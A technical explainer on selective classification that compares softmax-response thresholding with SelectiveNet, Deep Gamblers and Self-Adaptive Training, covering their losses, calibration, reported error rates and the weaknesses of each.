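# SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training: neural networks trained to abstain

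## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain, and what is the simplest way to do it?

Selective classification allows a classifier to decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A selective classifier classifies some inputs and abstains on the rest, which then go to a doctor, a loan officer, or a program that is slower and more expensive to run. The aim is to make fewer mistakes among the answers it does give.

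The idea goes back to the early days of pattern recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to design a system for reading badly printed characters that could refuse to classify a character. Engineers called this the reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name most researchers now use, selective classification.

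SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training are three methods from 2019 and 2020 that train a neural network to abstain. A much simpler approach is to train an ordinary network, measure how confident it is in each answer, and discard the least confident answers. The main question about all three methods is whether they beat this simpler approach, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions and one piece of theory.

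### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ maps an input $x$ to a class. The selection function $g$ maps the same input to 1 (give the answer $f(x)$) or 0 (abstain). Two numbers describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers:

$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$$

Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

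$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(g)}$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the loss. Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs. At 100% coverage, it equals the ordinary error rate of $f$, called the full-coverage error.

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, since a classifier can reach zero selective risk by answering one easy input correctly and refusing the rest. Researchers therefore usually plot the two against each other in a risk-coverage curve.

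Suppose a classifier labels ten images, we rank its answers from most to least confident, and the seventh and tenth are wrong. Lowering coverage means dropping answers from the bottom of the list.

| Coverage | Answers kept | Errors among them | Selective risk | Risk if both errors ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
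| 70% | 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The risk rises as coverage falls from 90% to 70%, because the classifier discards correct answers but keeps the mistake at rank seven. That one error is then divided by a smaller number of accepted predictions.

The last column shows the same classifier with the same two mistakes, but ranks them last. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as a benchmark. A classifier with full-coverage accuracy $a$ has zero risk at any coverage up to $a$ if its score ranks every error last. In the example, risk at 80% coverage is 12.5 points above this ideal, entirely because of the ranking. The ideal is seldom achievable on real data, because some inputs are inherently ambiguous and no score can predict which of them the classifier will get wrong.

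### Softmax response

The plain approach needs a confidence score, and a neural network already produces one. The last layer of a classification network gives one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax response is the largest of these, 0.67.

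That number can indicate the chance of being right because networks are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class. If 70% of the inputs that look exactly like $x$ are cats and the rest are dogs, a network that outputs $p$ for cat has an average loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$ on them, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. With any number of classes, the average loss is lowest when the outputs match the class posterior, the true probability of each class given the input. A network trained on finite data only approximates that minimum, and one large enough to fit all its training labels can end up close to 100% confident on nearly every training input.

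This matters less for abstention because the score only has to rank inputs correctly, and its absolute values can be off, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They described softmax response as long-standing folklore for which they knew no rigorous explanation. They tested it against Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the two scores gave nearly identical curves. On the much larger ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout.

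### Setting the cut-off

Any score $\kappa(x)$ becomes a selection function once it has a cut-off $\tau$. The classifier answers if $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Threshold calibration sets $\tau$ for a target coverage $c$ by taking the $100(1-c)$ percentile of the scores on a set of held-out inputs. For 80% coverage, a fifth of the held-out inputs score below $\tau$. This needs no labels, because coverage depends only on how many inputs score at or above the cut-off.

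The cut-off has to be chosen on held-out data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set cut-offs for softmax response on the CIFAR-10 training images, aiming for 75% coverage, but got 64% on the test images. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so a cut-off chosen on those images is too strict for new ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, choosing the cut-off on 5,000 held-out inputs puts the true coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

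Calibration works just as well on a score that a network has learned specifically for abstaining. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) apply the same percentile step to softmax response and to networks with a trained abstention output. This lets researchers compare quite different methods at equal coverage, based on how well each one ranks its inputs and how good its classifier is.

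### Three ways to state the goal

In practice, someone has to choose the coverage by deciding how much abstention is acceptable, and there are three common ways to do this.

The oldest approach sets a penalty for abstaining. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for an abstention. If the top class has posterior probability $m(x)$, the expected penalty for answering is $1 - m(x)$, so abstaining has the lower penalty exactly when $m(x) < 1 - d$. Chow's rule is to abstain in those cases. With $d = 0.1$, the classifier answers only when $m(x)$ is at least 0.9.

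It is often hard to say how bad an abstention is relative to an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where nobody has a good figure for how bad that is relative to a crash. One alternative is to fix the coverage and minimize the risk. For example, a clinic whose specialists can review 20% of all scans needs a classifier that answers the other 80% as accurately as possible. Chow considered this version in 1957, as the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and SelectiveNet adopts it. The other alternative is to set a maximum risk, say 1%, and maximize the coverage.

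Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three problems have the same form of solution. The classifier answers with the class that has the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss exceeds a cut-off. The solutions differ only in the cut-off and in the random choice between answering and abstaining when the loss is exactly at the cut-off.

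Geifman and El-Yaniv solved the fixed-risk version in 2017 for networks already trained in the ordinary way. Their method takes a few thousand labelled examples from outside the training set and sorts them by confidence. It tries a cut-off in the middle, counts the errors among the accepted examples, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count. If this upper limit is below the target, the method lowers the cut-off to accept more examples. Otherwise it raises the cut-off. For 5,000 examples, this binary search takes 13 rounds, and the method divides the permitted chance of failure among them so that the guarantee holds for all the rounds together.

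The results were good enough to make the plain approach a serious baseline. Their CIFAR-10 network had an error of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target error of 1% and a permitted failure probability of one in a thousand, the method kept 79% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. ImageNet was harder, and with a 2% target for error on the single best guess, the stronger of their two networks covered only 26% of the images. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which may not hold in deployment.

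### Why the top posterior is the best possible score

Suppose for a moment that the true class posterior is available. If $f$ answers with the most probable class, its chance of error on input $x$ is

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The selective risk is then $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,g(x)]/\phi(g)$. At a fixed coverage the denominator is constant, so the best selector minimizes the numerator by accepting the inputs with the smallest $r(x)$. If a selector instead accepts a batch of inputs with a 30% chance of error and refuses an equally large batch with a 10% chance, swapping the two batches lowers the risk without changing the coverage. Such swaps stop helping only when every accepted input has an $r(x)$ at or below that of every refused one, which is the same as ranking inputs by their top posterior and accepting the highest.

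For each input, $f$ has the lowest chance of error when it predicts the most probable class, regardless of which inputs $g$ accepts. The ideal classifier is therefore the same at 70% coverage as at 100%, and with perfect knowledge of the posterior, training $f$ and $g$ jointly would gain nothing.

A real network can only estimate the posterior probabilities, and Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed how errors in those estimates break Chow's rule. In their two-class example, the estimated posterior is too high for one class and too low for the other in the region where the classes overlap. A single cut-off then accepts inputs it should refuse for one class and refuses inputs it should accept for the other, and no value of the cut-off fixes both errors. They proposed a separate cut-off for each class and reported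 better accuracy at equal rejection rates on aerial and radar images of farmland. Their argument against a single cut-off doesn't depend on that experiment, which is weak evidence because they fitted the cut-offs on the test data, where several adjustable cut-offs have an obvious advantage over one.

Estimation errors do this damage only when they change how the network ranks its predictions, though. A network that reports 99% confidence when its true chance of being right is 80%, and 90% when it is 60%, is badly overconfident but still ranks its predictions perfectly. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual corrections for overconfidence, which stretch or squeeze the scores while largely preserving their order, do little for selective accuracy. Even when softmax response ranks predictions badly, a learned selector is not the only remedy. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023)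 evaluates post-hoc methods, which give a trained network a different confidence score without retraining or modifying it.

That leaves two ways a learned selector could help. It may rank inputs better than the network's own probabilities do. Or the training that produces it may improve the classifier, so that the classifier makes fewer errors on the inputs it answers even if the selector is no better than softmax response. Either would lower the risk-coverage curve in the same way. To tell them apart, one has to compare different scores on the same trained network, and then compare different training methods using the same score.

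In 2019 the second possibility, training $f$ and $g$ together, looked promising. Geifman and El-Yaniv had called this the most challenging open question at the end of their 2017 paper, and they argued for it in *SelectiveNet* with the example of an exam. The exam has ten questions, one on each topic of the course, and students must answer exactly five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably get the better grade, because she spent all her time on questions she would answer. A network trained on every input and given a cut-off afterwards is in Bob's position. Alice's advantage depends on study time being limited. A student who can master all ten topics loses nothing by doing so, just as the ideal classifier is the same at every coverage.

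## How does SelectiveNet learn which inputs to reject?

SelectiveNet trains a classifier and its selection function together, as parts of one network with one loss. Inputs with low selection values have little influence on training. The user has to choose the target coverage $c$ before training.

### One body and three heads

Most of the network is a shared body, which can have any standard architecture and turns each input into numerical features. Three small output heads use those features. The prediction head $f$ gives class probabilities, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The selection head $g$ ends in a single sigmoid unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means "answer" and one near 0 means "abstain".

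The auxiliary head $h$ does the same task as the prediction head $f$ and outputs its own class probabilities. The network uses $h$ only in training, where it influences what the body learns. For a new input $x$, the network outputs the top class from $f$ if $g(x)$ is above 0.5 and abstains otherwise.

### The loss

On a batch of $m$ training examples, let $\ell_i$ be the prediction head's loss on example $i$, and $g_i$ the selection head's output. The average selection value stands in for coverage:

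$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i$$

The loss for these two heads is the selective risk, with each example weighted by its selection value, plus a penalty if coverage falls short of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \hat\phi)^2$$

The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss that gives every example equal weight. Training minimizes a mixture of the two:

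$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda = 32$, which they found large enough to maintain coverage throughout training. They used $\alpha = 0.5$, an even split, without tuning it.

Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 0.8. Without a penalty, the network could reduce its selective risk to 0.1 by putting all the weight on the easiest example. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty.

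| Selection values | Average | Selective risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.382 | 0.320 | 0.702 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.584 | 0 | 0.584 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

In the first row, the network gives the hard example little weight, but coverage is ten points short and the penalty nearly doubles the loss. Raising the hard example's value to 0.6 increases the selective risk but lowers the total loss, so the coverage constraint favors including the example. The third row reaches the same coverage with a lower loss by raising the three easier examples to 1 and giving the hard one only the remaining weight.

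Training moves towards something like the third row because of how the selective risk $r$ responds to a single selection value:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial g_i} = \frac{\ell_i - r}{\sum_j g_j}$$

Raising an example's selection value lowers the risk if its loss is below the current weighted average and increases the risk if its loss is above it. The penalty pushes all the selection values up equally whenever coverage is too low. The values for easy examples therefore drift towards 1, and the hardest examples end up with whatever weight is still needed to meet the coverage target. No label marks an example as hard, so the selection head has to learn this from the relative size of the losses. It must find features that predict them, because at test time there is no true label from which to compute a loss.

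### Why the auxiliary head is there

The same weights determine how much the prediction head learns from each example. In the first row of the table, the hard example has a weight of 0.2 out of a total of 2.8, or about 7%. That is reasonable if the network can't learn to predict the example correctly. But early in training the network has no useful features yet, and an example may have a high loss just because of the random initialization. The selection head then gives that example a lower value, the prediction head learns less from it, and its loss stays high.

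Geifman and El-Yaniv warned that without the auxiliary head, the network would settle on a fraction $c$ of the training set too early and overfit to "the wrong subset". The auxiliary loss gives each of the four examples a weight of 25%, whatever the selection head outputs. When the two losses are weighted equally, the hard example's weight in the body's training rises from 7% to about 16%. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this reasoning to justify the auxiliary head, and they gave no error rates for a network without it.

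The auxiliary head also makes SelectiveNet less like Alice than the exam story suggests. Half of the loss trains the network's body on all inputs, and only the other half focuses training on the inputs that the network will answer.

### Getting the coverage right

SelectiveNet's coverage in use differs from the target set in its loss. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for 70% coverage answered 77.34% of the test images, those trained for 75% answered 80.17%, and those trained for 95% answered 90.99%. Over six targets, coverage missed the target by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

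Part of the reason is that the loss and the finished network measure coverage differently. Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, pointed out that SelectiveNet gives each example a fractional weight during training instead of selecting or rejecting it. In the second row of the table, the selection values average 0.8, which meets the target, but all four are above 0.5, so the finished network would answer every input. Salem and colleagues changed training to draw a hard yes or no for each example and use a smooth approximation only to compute the gradients. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this cut the error at 80% coverage from 7.4% to 6.7%, but made no real difference at 50% or 60%.

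For coverage itself there is an easier remedy, which is to replace the fixed cut-off of 0.5 using the threshold calibration described earlier. Geifman and El-Yaniv bounded the remaining miss with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. With $n$ held-out inputs,

$$\Pr(|\phi - c| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

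The exponent printed in their paper lacks its minus sign. Without it, the bound on a probability would always be at least 2, which says nothing. The formula that they go on to use is correct: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the miss is no larger than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many held-out inputs. With 1,250 inputs instead of 5,000, the earlier margin of about two points becomes nearly four. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a cut-off fixed in advance, and this one is computed from the held-out inputs. The conclusion still holds because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for all possible cut-offs at once.

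Calibration also seems to work well in practice. When Pugnana and colleagues calibrated 18 methods to coverage targets between 70% and 99%, the shortfalls were generally small. On datasets with more than two classes, SelectiveNet with its own selection head never fell more than five points short.

### The results in 2019

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested calibrated SelectiveNets on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, Cats vs. Dogs, and SVHN, which contains cropped photographs of house numbers. The body was VGG-16, a standard image network. For comparison they trained an ordinary classifier with the same body and used softmax response. These are some of the error rates on the answered images:

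| Image set | Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 95% | 1.62% | 1.91% |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 80% | 0.35% | 0.68% |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.40% | 1.39% |
| SVHN | 80% | 0.53% | 0.61% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv described this as a consistent improvement and a new state of the art. SelectiveNet did have lower error in nearly every comparison, with no gain on SVHN at 95% coverage. Some of the relative gains are large, such as the near-halving of the error on Cats vs. Dogs, but they involve very few images. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet made about 14 mistakes instead of 27 in 4,000 answers on Cats vs. Dogs, and about 69 instead of 84 in 8,000 on CIFAR-10. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, reproduced the CIFAR-10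 error rate of 0.86% with their own code, but considered the dataset too close to solved for differences this small to be strong evidence.

More basically, the tables can't show whether SelectiveNet led because it ranked inputs better or because its classifier was better. Their full-coverage row gives the same error for every method, evidently from one ordinary network, so it doesn't show how good SelectiveNet's own classifier was.

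SelectiveNet can also predict quantities, where softmax response isn't available because there are no class probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with Monte Carlo dropout on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, predicting the strength of each from its ingredients and age. The mean squared error was 30.48 for SelectiveNet and 35.53 for dropout at 80% coverage, and 26.81 and 28.90 at 50%. The paper's text gives SelectiveNet's relative advantage below 90% coverage as "26.81% to 30.48%", but those numbers are its mean squared errors at 50% and 80% coverage. Judging by the results table, the advantage was between 7% and 17%.

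Even the results in the table may reflect the training settings more than the method. Salem and colleagues repeated the SelectiveNet half of this test with a learning rate that decreased over time instead of a constant one, and the squared error at 50% coverage fell from 26.81 to 14.43. They didn't rerun dropout, so we don't know how much of SelectiveNet's advantage would remain if both methods were better tuned.

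### Does each coverage need its own network?

If the exam analogy is right, a network trained for 70% coverage should perform best at 70%. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks for five target coverages and calibrating each network to all five. The table shows the error rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Trained for | Used at 70% | Used at 75% | Used at 80% | Used at 85% | Used at 90% |
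|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | **0.31** | **0.48** | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | **2.40** |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | **0.79** | **1.35** | 2.43 |

The matching network is best only in the 75% column. Geifman and El-Yaniv read the table more favorably because the matching network is always within the margin of error of the best one, and they took the worse results elsewhere as a sign that training does adapt the network to its target. The results at the extremes give this some support. Training for 90% coverage and using the network at 70% raises the error from 0.32% to 0.51%, although the three runs varied a lot. The differences in the middle of the table are tiny. At 80% coverage, the matching network made about six more mistakes in 8,000 answers than the one trained for 90%.

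The table suggests that SelectiveNet's lead over softmax response has little to do with training for the coverage at which the network is tested. At 80% coverage, softmax response had an error of 1.05%, and all five SelectiveNet networks beat it, including those trained for quite different coverages. Specializing in a particular 80% of the images therefore does not seem to explain most of their advantage.

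Geifman and El-Yaniv also had some visual evidence for specialization. They took a network trained for 70% coverage and plotted its internal features in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar inputs close together. Rejected airplanes, ships and birds were jumbled together in SelectiveNet, whereas in the ordinary network even the rejected images fell into fairly clear groups by class. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggested that SelectiveNet was devoting its capacity to the images it would accept. That's plausible, but the plot shows only that SelectiveNet separates the rejected images less well, which is to be expected when they carry little weight in the loss. It doesn't show that the accepted images benefit.

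Feng and colleagues followed the recommendation to train one SelectiveNet per coverage, and each network took 2.75 days to train on ImageNet-100. At that rate, a risk-coverage curve with ten points takes about four weeks of computing. Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training don't use a target coverage in training, so a single network covers the whole curve, and training it took two days.

### Collapse at low coverage

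None of the 2019 image tests went below 70% coverage. Feng and colleagues tested SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100 at coverages down to 10%. The error fell as expected to 0.58% at 40% coverage, then rose to 1.04% at 30%, about 49% at 20%, and 99% at 10%.

There were enough easy images, since an ordinary network with softmax response had an error rate of only 0.2% at 10% coverage. With 100 equally common classes, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image has an error rate of exactly 99%. The prediction head itself had failed, because the same networks still had a 99% error rate when softmax response chose the images instead of the selection head.

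Feng and colleagues suggested that the loss allows the network to ignore most of its training data with little penalty. The formula partly supports this. Selection values can't exceed 1 and must average about $c$, so the network can give zero weight to roughly a fifth of the examples with a target of 80%, and to nine-tenths with a target of 10%. In a batch of 128 images from 100 classes, the lower target could leave the prediction head learning from about 13 images.

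This is still a hypothesis, and it leaves part of the collapse unexplained. Low selection values alone do no harm. If every example has a value of 0.1, the weights cancel out and the selective risk is the ordinary average loss, so the damage requires very uneven weights. The auxiliary head was also meant to prevent this problem, and it keeps training the body on every image even when the target coverage is 10%. Checking the auxiliary head's accuracy in a collapsed network would show whether the body had failed too, or only the prediction head.

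The collapse does not always happen. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, also ran SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100 and measured an error of 4.00% at 10% coverage. That is poor for the easiest tenth of the images, but far below 99%. The two results may not conflict. A network trained for a high coverage and then calibrated down to 10% cannot ignore nine-tenths of its data during training, and the cross-calibration table suggests that moderate mismatches between training coverage and calibrated coverage have little effect on error.

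Mishra and colleagues instead attributed the weak results at low coverage to a large network's ability to fit its training set almost perfectly, which leaves nearly every training example with a loss close to zero. The differences $\ell_i - r$ that train the selection head then almost vanish, and images that would be hard if they were new look as easy as the rest. They added a term to the loss that pulls each selection value towards the softmax response for the same image. With this term, the error at 10% coverage dropped from 4.00% to 0.93%.

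The improvement is substantial, but their explanation for it is incomplete. When the network classifies a training image correctly, its highest probability is $e^{-\ell_i}$, so the softmax response contains the same information as the loss $\ell_i$. If the losses are too uniform to reveal the hard images, so are the softmax responses. The gain may instead come from giving the selection head a target value for each image, whereas the original loss only compares that image with the rest of the batch.

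## How do Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training use an extra "abstain" class?

Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training replace SelectiveNet's separate selection head with one more output in the classifier's last layer. A network for ten classes then has eleven outputs, the last for abstention, and a single softmax divides the probability among them. No training image has the label "abstain", so the loss function has to reward the network for putting probability on that class. For a new input, the network predicts the most probable real class unless the abstention probability is above a cut-off. Calibration can set this cut-off for any coverage without retraining.

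### A horse race with money held back

*Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin Liu and colleagues, 2019) takes its loss function from the mathematics of gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets repeatedly and can reinvest the winnings. Staking everything on the favorite maximizes the expected amount of money, but the favorite eventually loses and the gambler goes broke. Kelly's gambler instead maximizes the expected logarithm of the capital, and in the long run almost certainly overtakes anyone who divides the money by a different fixed rule.

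Suppose $K$ horses run, and a bet on the winner returns $o$ times the stake. The gambler puts a share $p_k$ of the money on horse $k$ and keeps a share $p_0$ in reserve. If horse $y$ wins, the race multiplies the gambler's capital by $o\,p_y + p_0$. In a classifier, the horses are the classes, the image is inside information about the race, and the softmax outputs are the bets. Maximizing the logarithm of the return is the same as minimizing

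$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_0}{o}\right)$$

With a payoff of $o = 2$, a network that assigns a probability of 0.2 to the true class and 0.5 to abstaining has a loss of $-\log(0.2 + 0.25)$, or 0.80. If it assigned all the probability to abstaining, the loss would be $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the true class is. The loss is zero when all the probability is on the true class and infinite when it is all on a wrong class.

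The payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and the number of classes, $K$. At $o = 1$, a winning bet only returns the stake, so the network can bring its loss to zero by abstaining on every image. At $o = K$, the gambler can bet equally on every horse and get all the money back whichever wins, so there is no reason to hold any in reserve. Above $K$, equal bets guarantee a profit, and the best network never uses the abstention class.

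Within that range, a higher payoff makes abstaining less attractive. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up by Liu and others, mistakenly states the opposite when it introduces the loss, but its theorems agree with the account here.

### Why a low payoff needs a warm-up

Low payoffs cause trouble at the start of training. Differentiating the loss shows that each training step has the same effect as a step of ordinary cross-entropy with a divided target, which gives part of its weight to the true class and the rest to abstaining:

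$$w_y = \frac{p_y}{p_y + p_0/o}, \qquad w_0 = \frac{p_0/o}{p_y + p_0/o}$$

An untrained network for ten classes assigns about 0.09 to each of its eleven outputs. With $o = 2$, the target for abstaining is 0.33 on every image. The remaining 0.67 goes to the true class, which varies from image to image. Because the network can't yet distinguish the images, each class in effect gets the average target of 0.067, which is below its current 0.09. So the abstention output rises and all ten class outputs fall.

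This can stop the network from learning anything. Once abstaining has 99% of the probability and ten real classes split the other 1% equally, the gradient that raises the true class's score is only about 0.001. With cross-entropy, it would be 0.9 for a network that gives ten classes equal probability and has no abstain option. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* calls lowering the loss by abstaining "trivial learning".

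*Deep Gamblers* avoids the problem by training with cross-entropy first and switching to the gambler's loss once the network has learned to make some useful predictions. The follow-up instead gives each image its own payoff, computed from the network's current bets. This payoff equals $K$ when the bets are spread evenly, so abstaining has no advantage at first. The payoff falls towards 1 as the network concentrates its bets on one class.

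### What the ideal gambler holds back

If the network knew the class posterior, the published loss would determine exactly how much it should put on abstaining. Let $q_1 \ge q_2 \ge \dots$ be the true class probabilities for an image, from largest to smallest. The average loss is $-\sum_k q_k \log(p_k + p_0/o)$. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between any two outputs in use makes no difference, and from this it follows that every class with a bet on it satisfies

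$$q_k = p_k + \frac{p_0}{o}$$

If only the top class is worth a bet, then $p_1 = 1 - p_0$, and solving for the reservation gives

$$p_0 = \frac{o\,(1 - q_1)}{o - 1}$$

With $o = 2$, the network should hold back 0.2 when the top class has a 90% chance, and 0.8 when it has a 60% chance. If $q_1$ is $1/o$ or less, a bet on the top class returns no more than its stake on average, so the network should hold back everything.

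Sometimes several classes are worth a bet. Kelly solved this case too, for horses with different payoffs. With equal payoffs and bets on the top $s$ classes, the solution becomes

$$p_0 = \frac{1 - (q_1 + \dots + q_s)}{1 - s/o}$$

where $s$ is whichever number below $o$ makes the reservation smallest. For payoffs up to 2, that means at most one bet. The reservation then never rises as the top posterior rises, so it never ranks two inputs against the top posterior, which is the best possible score. It can still lose information, because every input with a top posterior of $1/o$ or less has the same reservation of 1.

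Above 2 the reservation can rank inputs in the wrong order. These are the optimal values for three images at $o = 2.2$:

| Class posteriors | Chance of error | Optimal reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 10% | 0.183 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50% | 0.917 |

The first and third images have the same top posterior but are at opposite ends of the scale. If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and can't be anything else, betting half the money on each returns 1.1 times the total stake either way, so the gambler makes a sure profit and holds back nothing. But a selective classifier has to give one answer and will be wrong half the time, yet it would answer this image before the one it can classify with 90% certainty.

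At this payoff, such reversals require an unusual image. A second bet is worthwhile only if the runner-up has more than $1/(o-1)$ of the probability left over by the favorite, which is 83% at $o = 2.2$ but only 20% at $o = 6$. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* states the one-bet formula for every payoff up to the number of classes, but its proof treats the leftover probability as evenly spread over the wrong classes. The formula is correct in that case, but photographs often don't fit it, since a blurry cat looks much more like a dog than like a truck.

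All of this describes an ideal network. A real one is trained on images that each have a single label, and if it is large enough to memorize those labels, it minimizes its training loss by betting everything on them and nothing on abstaining. In *Careful Deep Learning*, a talk on the method, Liu (2019) pointed out that the optimum can be solved without looking at the image, so there "should be no 'magic'", and suggested that the method works because of how training unfolds. *Deep Gamblers* likewise attributed the method's value to the features the network learns rather than to the rejection score.

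There is some evidence that the gambler's loss changes what a network learns. On handwritten digits with 80% of the training labels corrupted, *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* reports that an ordinary network memorized every label and reached 19% accuracy on the test images. With the gambler's loss, the network fitted only about 30% of the labels and reached 76%. But the effect isn't reliable. On CIFAR-10 with 20%, 50% or 65% of the labels corrupted, the gambler's loss alone did about as well as cross-entropy or slightly worse. The gains at the two higher noise levels came from adjusting the payoff during training or stopping early.

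### Self-Adaptive Training

Self-Adaptive Training began as a method for coping with wrong labels. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained an ordinary network on them. At its best, the network predicted the true class for about 80% of the training images, although only 60% of the labels were correct. Later in training, it memorized the wrong labels and its accuracy on the true classes fell. Huang and colleagues concluded that the network's own predictions could help correct the training labels.

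Their method stores a target $t$ for every training image, a list of class probabilities that starts as the given label. After an initial period, each pass through the data (an epoch) moves the target a little towards the network's prediction $p$:

$$t \leftarrow \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\, p$$

This moving average smooths out unstable predictions and can eventually replace a wrong label completely, whereas a fixed mixture of label and prediction would always keep some weight on it. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomized, the final targets pointed to the correct class for 94.6% of the training images. Removing the moving average cut test accuracy from 92.6% to 72.0%.

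For selective classification, Huang and colleagues added an abstention class and used the target differently. The loss on an image with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,t_y \log p_y + (1 - t_y)\log p_0\,\right]$$

Here $t_y$ is the target's weight on the given label. While it is close to 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If the network keeps giving the label a low probability, $t_y$ falls and the rest of the weight goes to the abstain class. None goes to the other classes, so this version doesn't correct labels.

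For a hard image, $t_y$ might start at 1 while the prediction $p_y$ stays at 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the first update gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$, and the second gives 0.848. After $n$ updates the target is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^n$, which is about 0.48 after ten. By then, the loss puts over half of its weight on abstaining.

The targets moved much more slowly in the published experiments. According to the paper's appendix, Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.99$ and trained for 300 epochs, updating the targets from the first epoch. At that setting, the hard image would need 98 epochs before the abstain class had more than half the weight. The slow average also limits the damage from poor predictions early in training, which may be why they could drop their default 60-epoch waiting period for noisy labels. The network was VGG-16, as in the SelectiveNet experiments.

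Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training both in effect divide the target between the true class and abstaining. The gambler's loss sets the division from the current outputs and the payoff, while Self-Adaptive Training uses a record of past predictions. This difference is smaller than Huang and colleagues implied when they presented the Self-Adaptive Training loss as an explicit signal for learning the abstention class, which they said earlier methods lacked.

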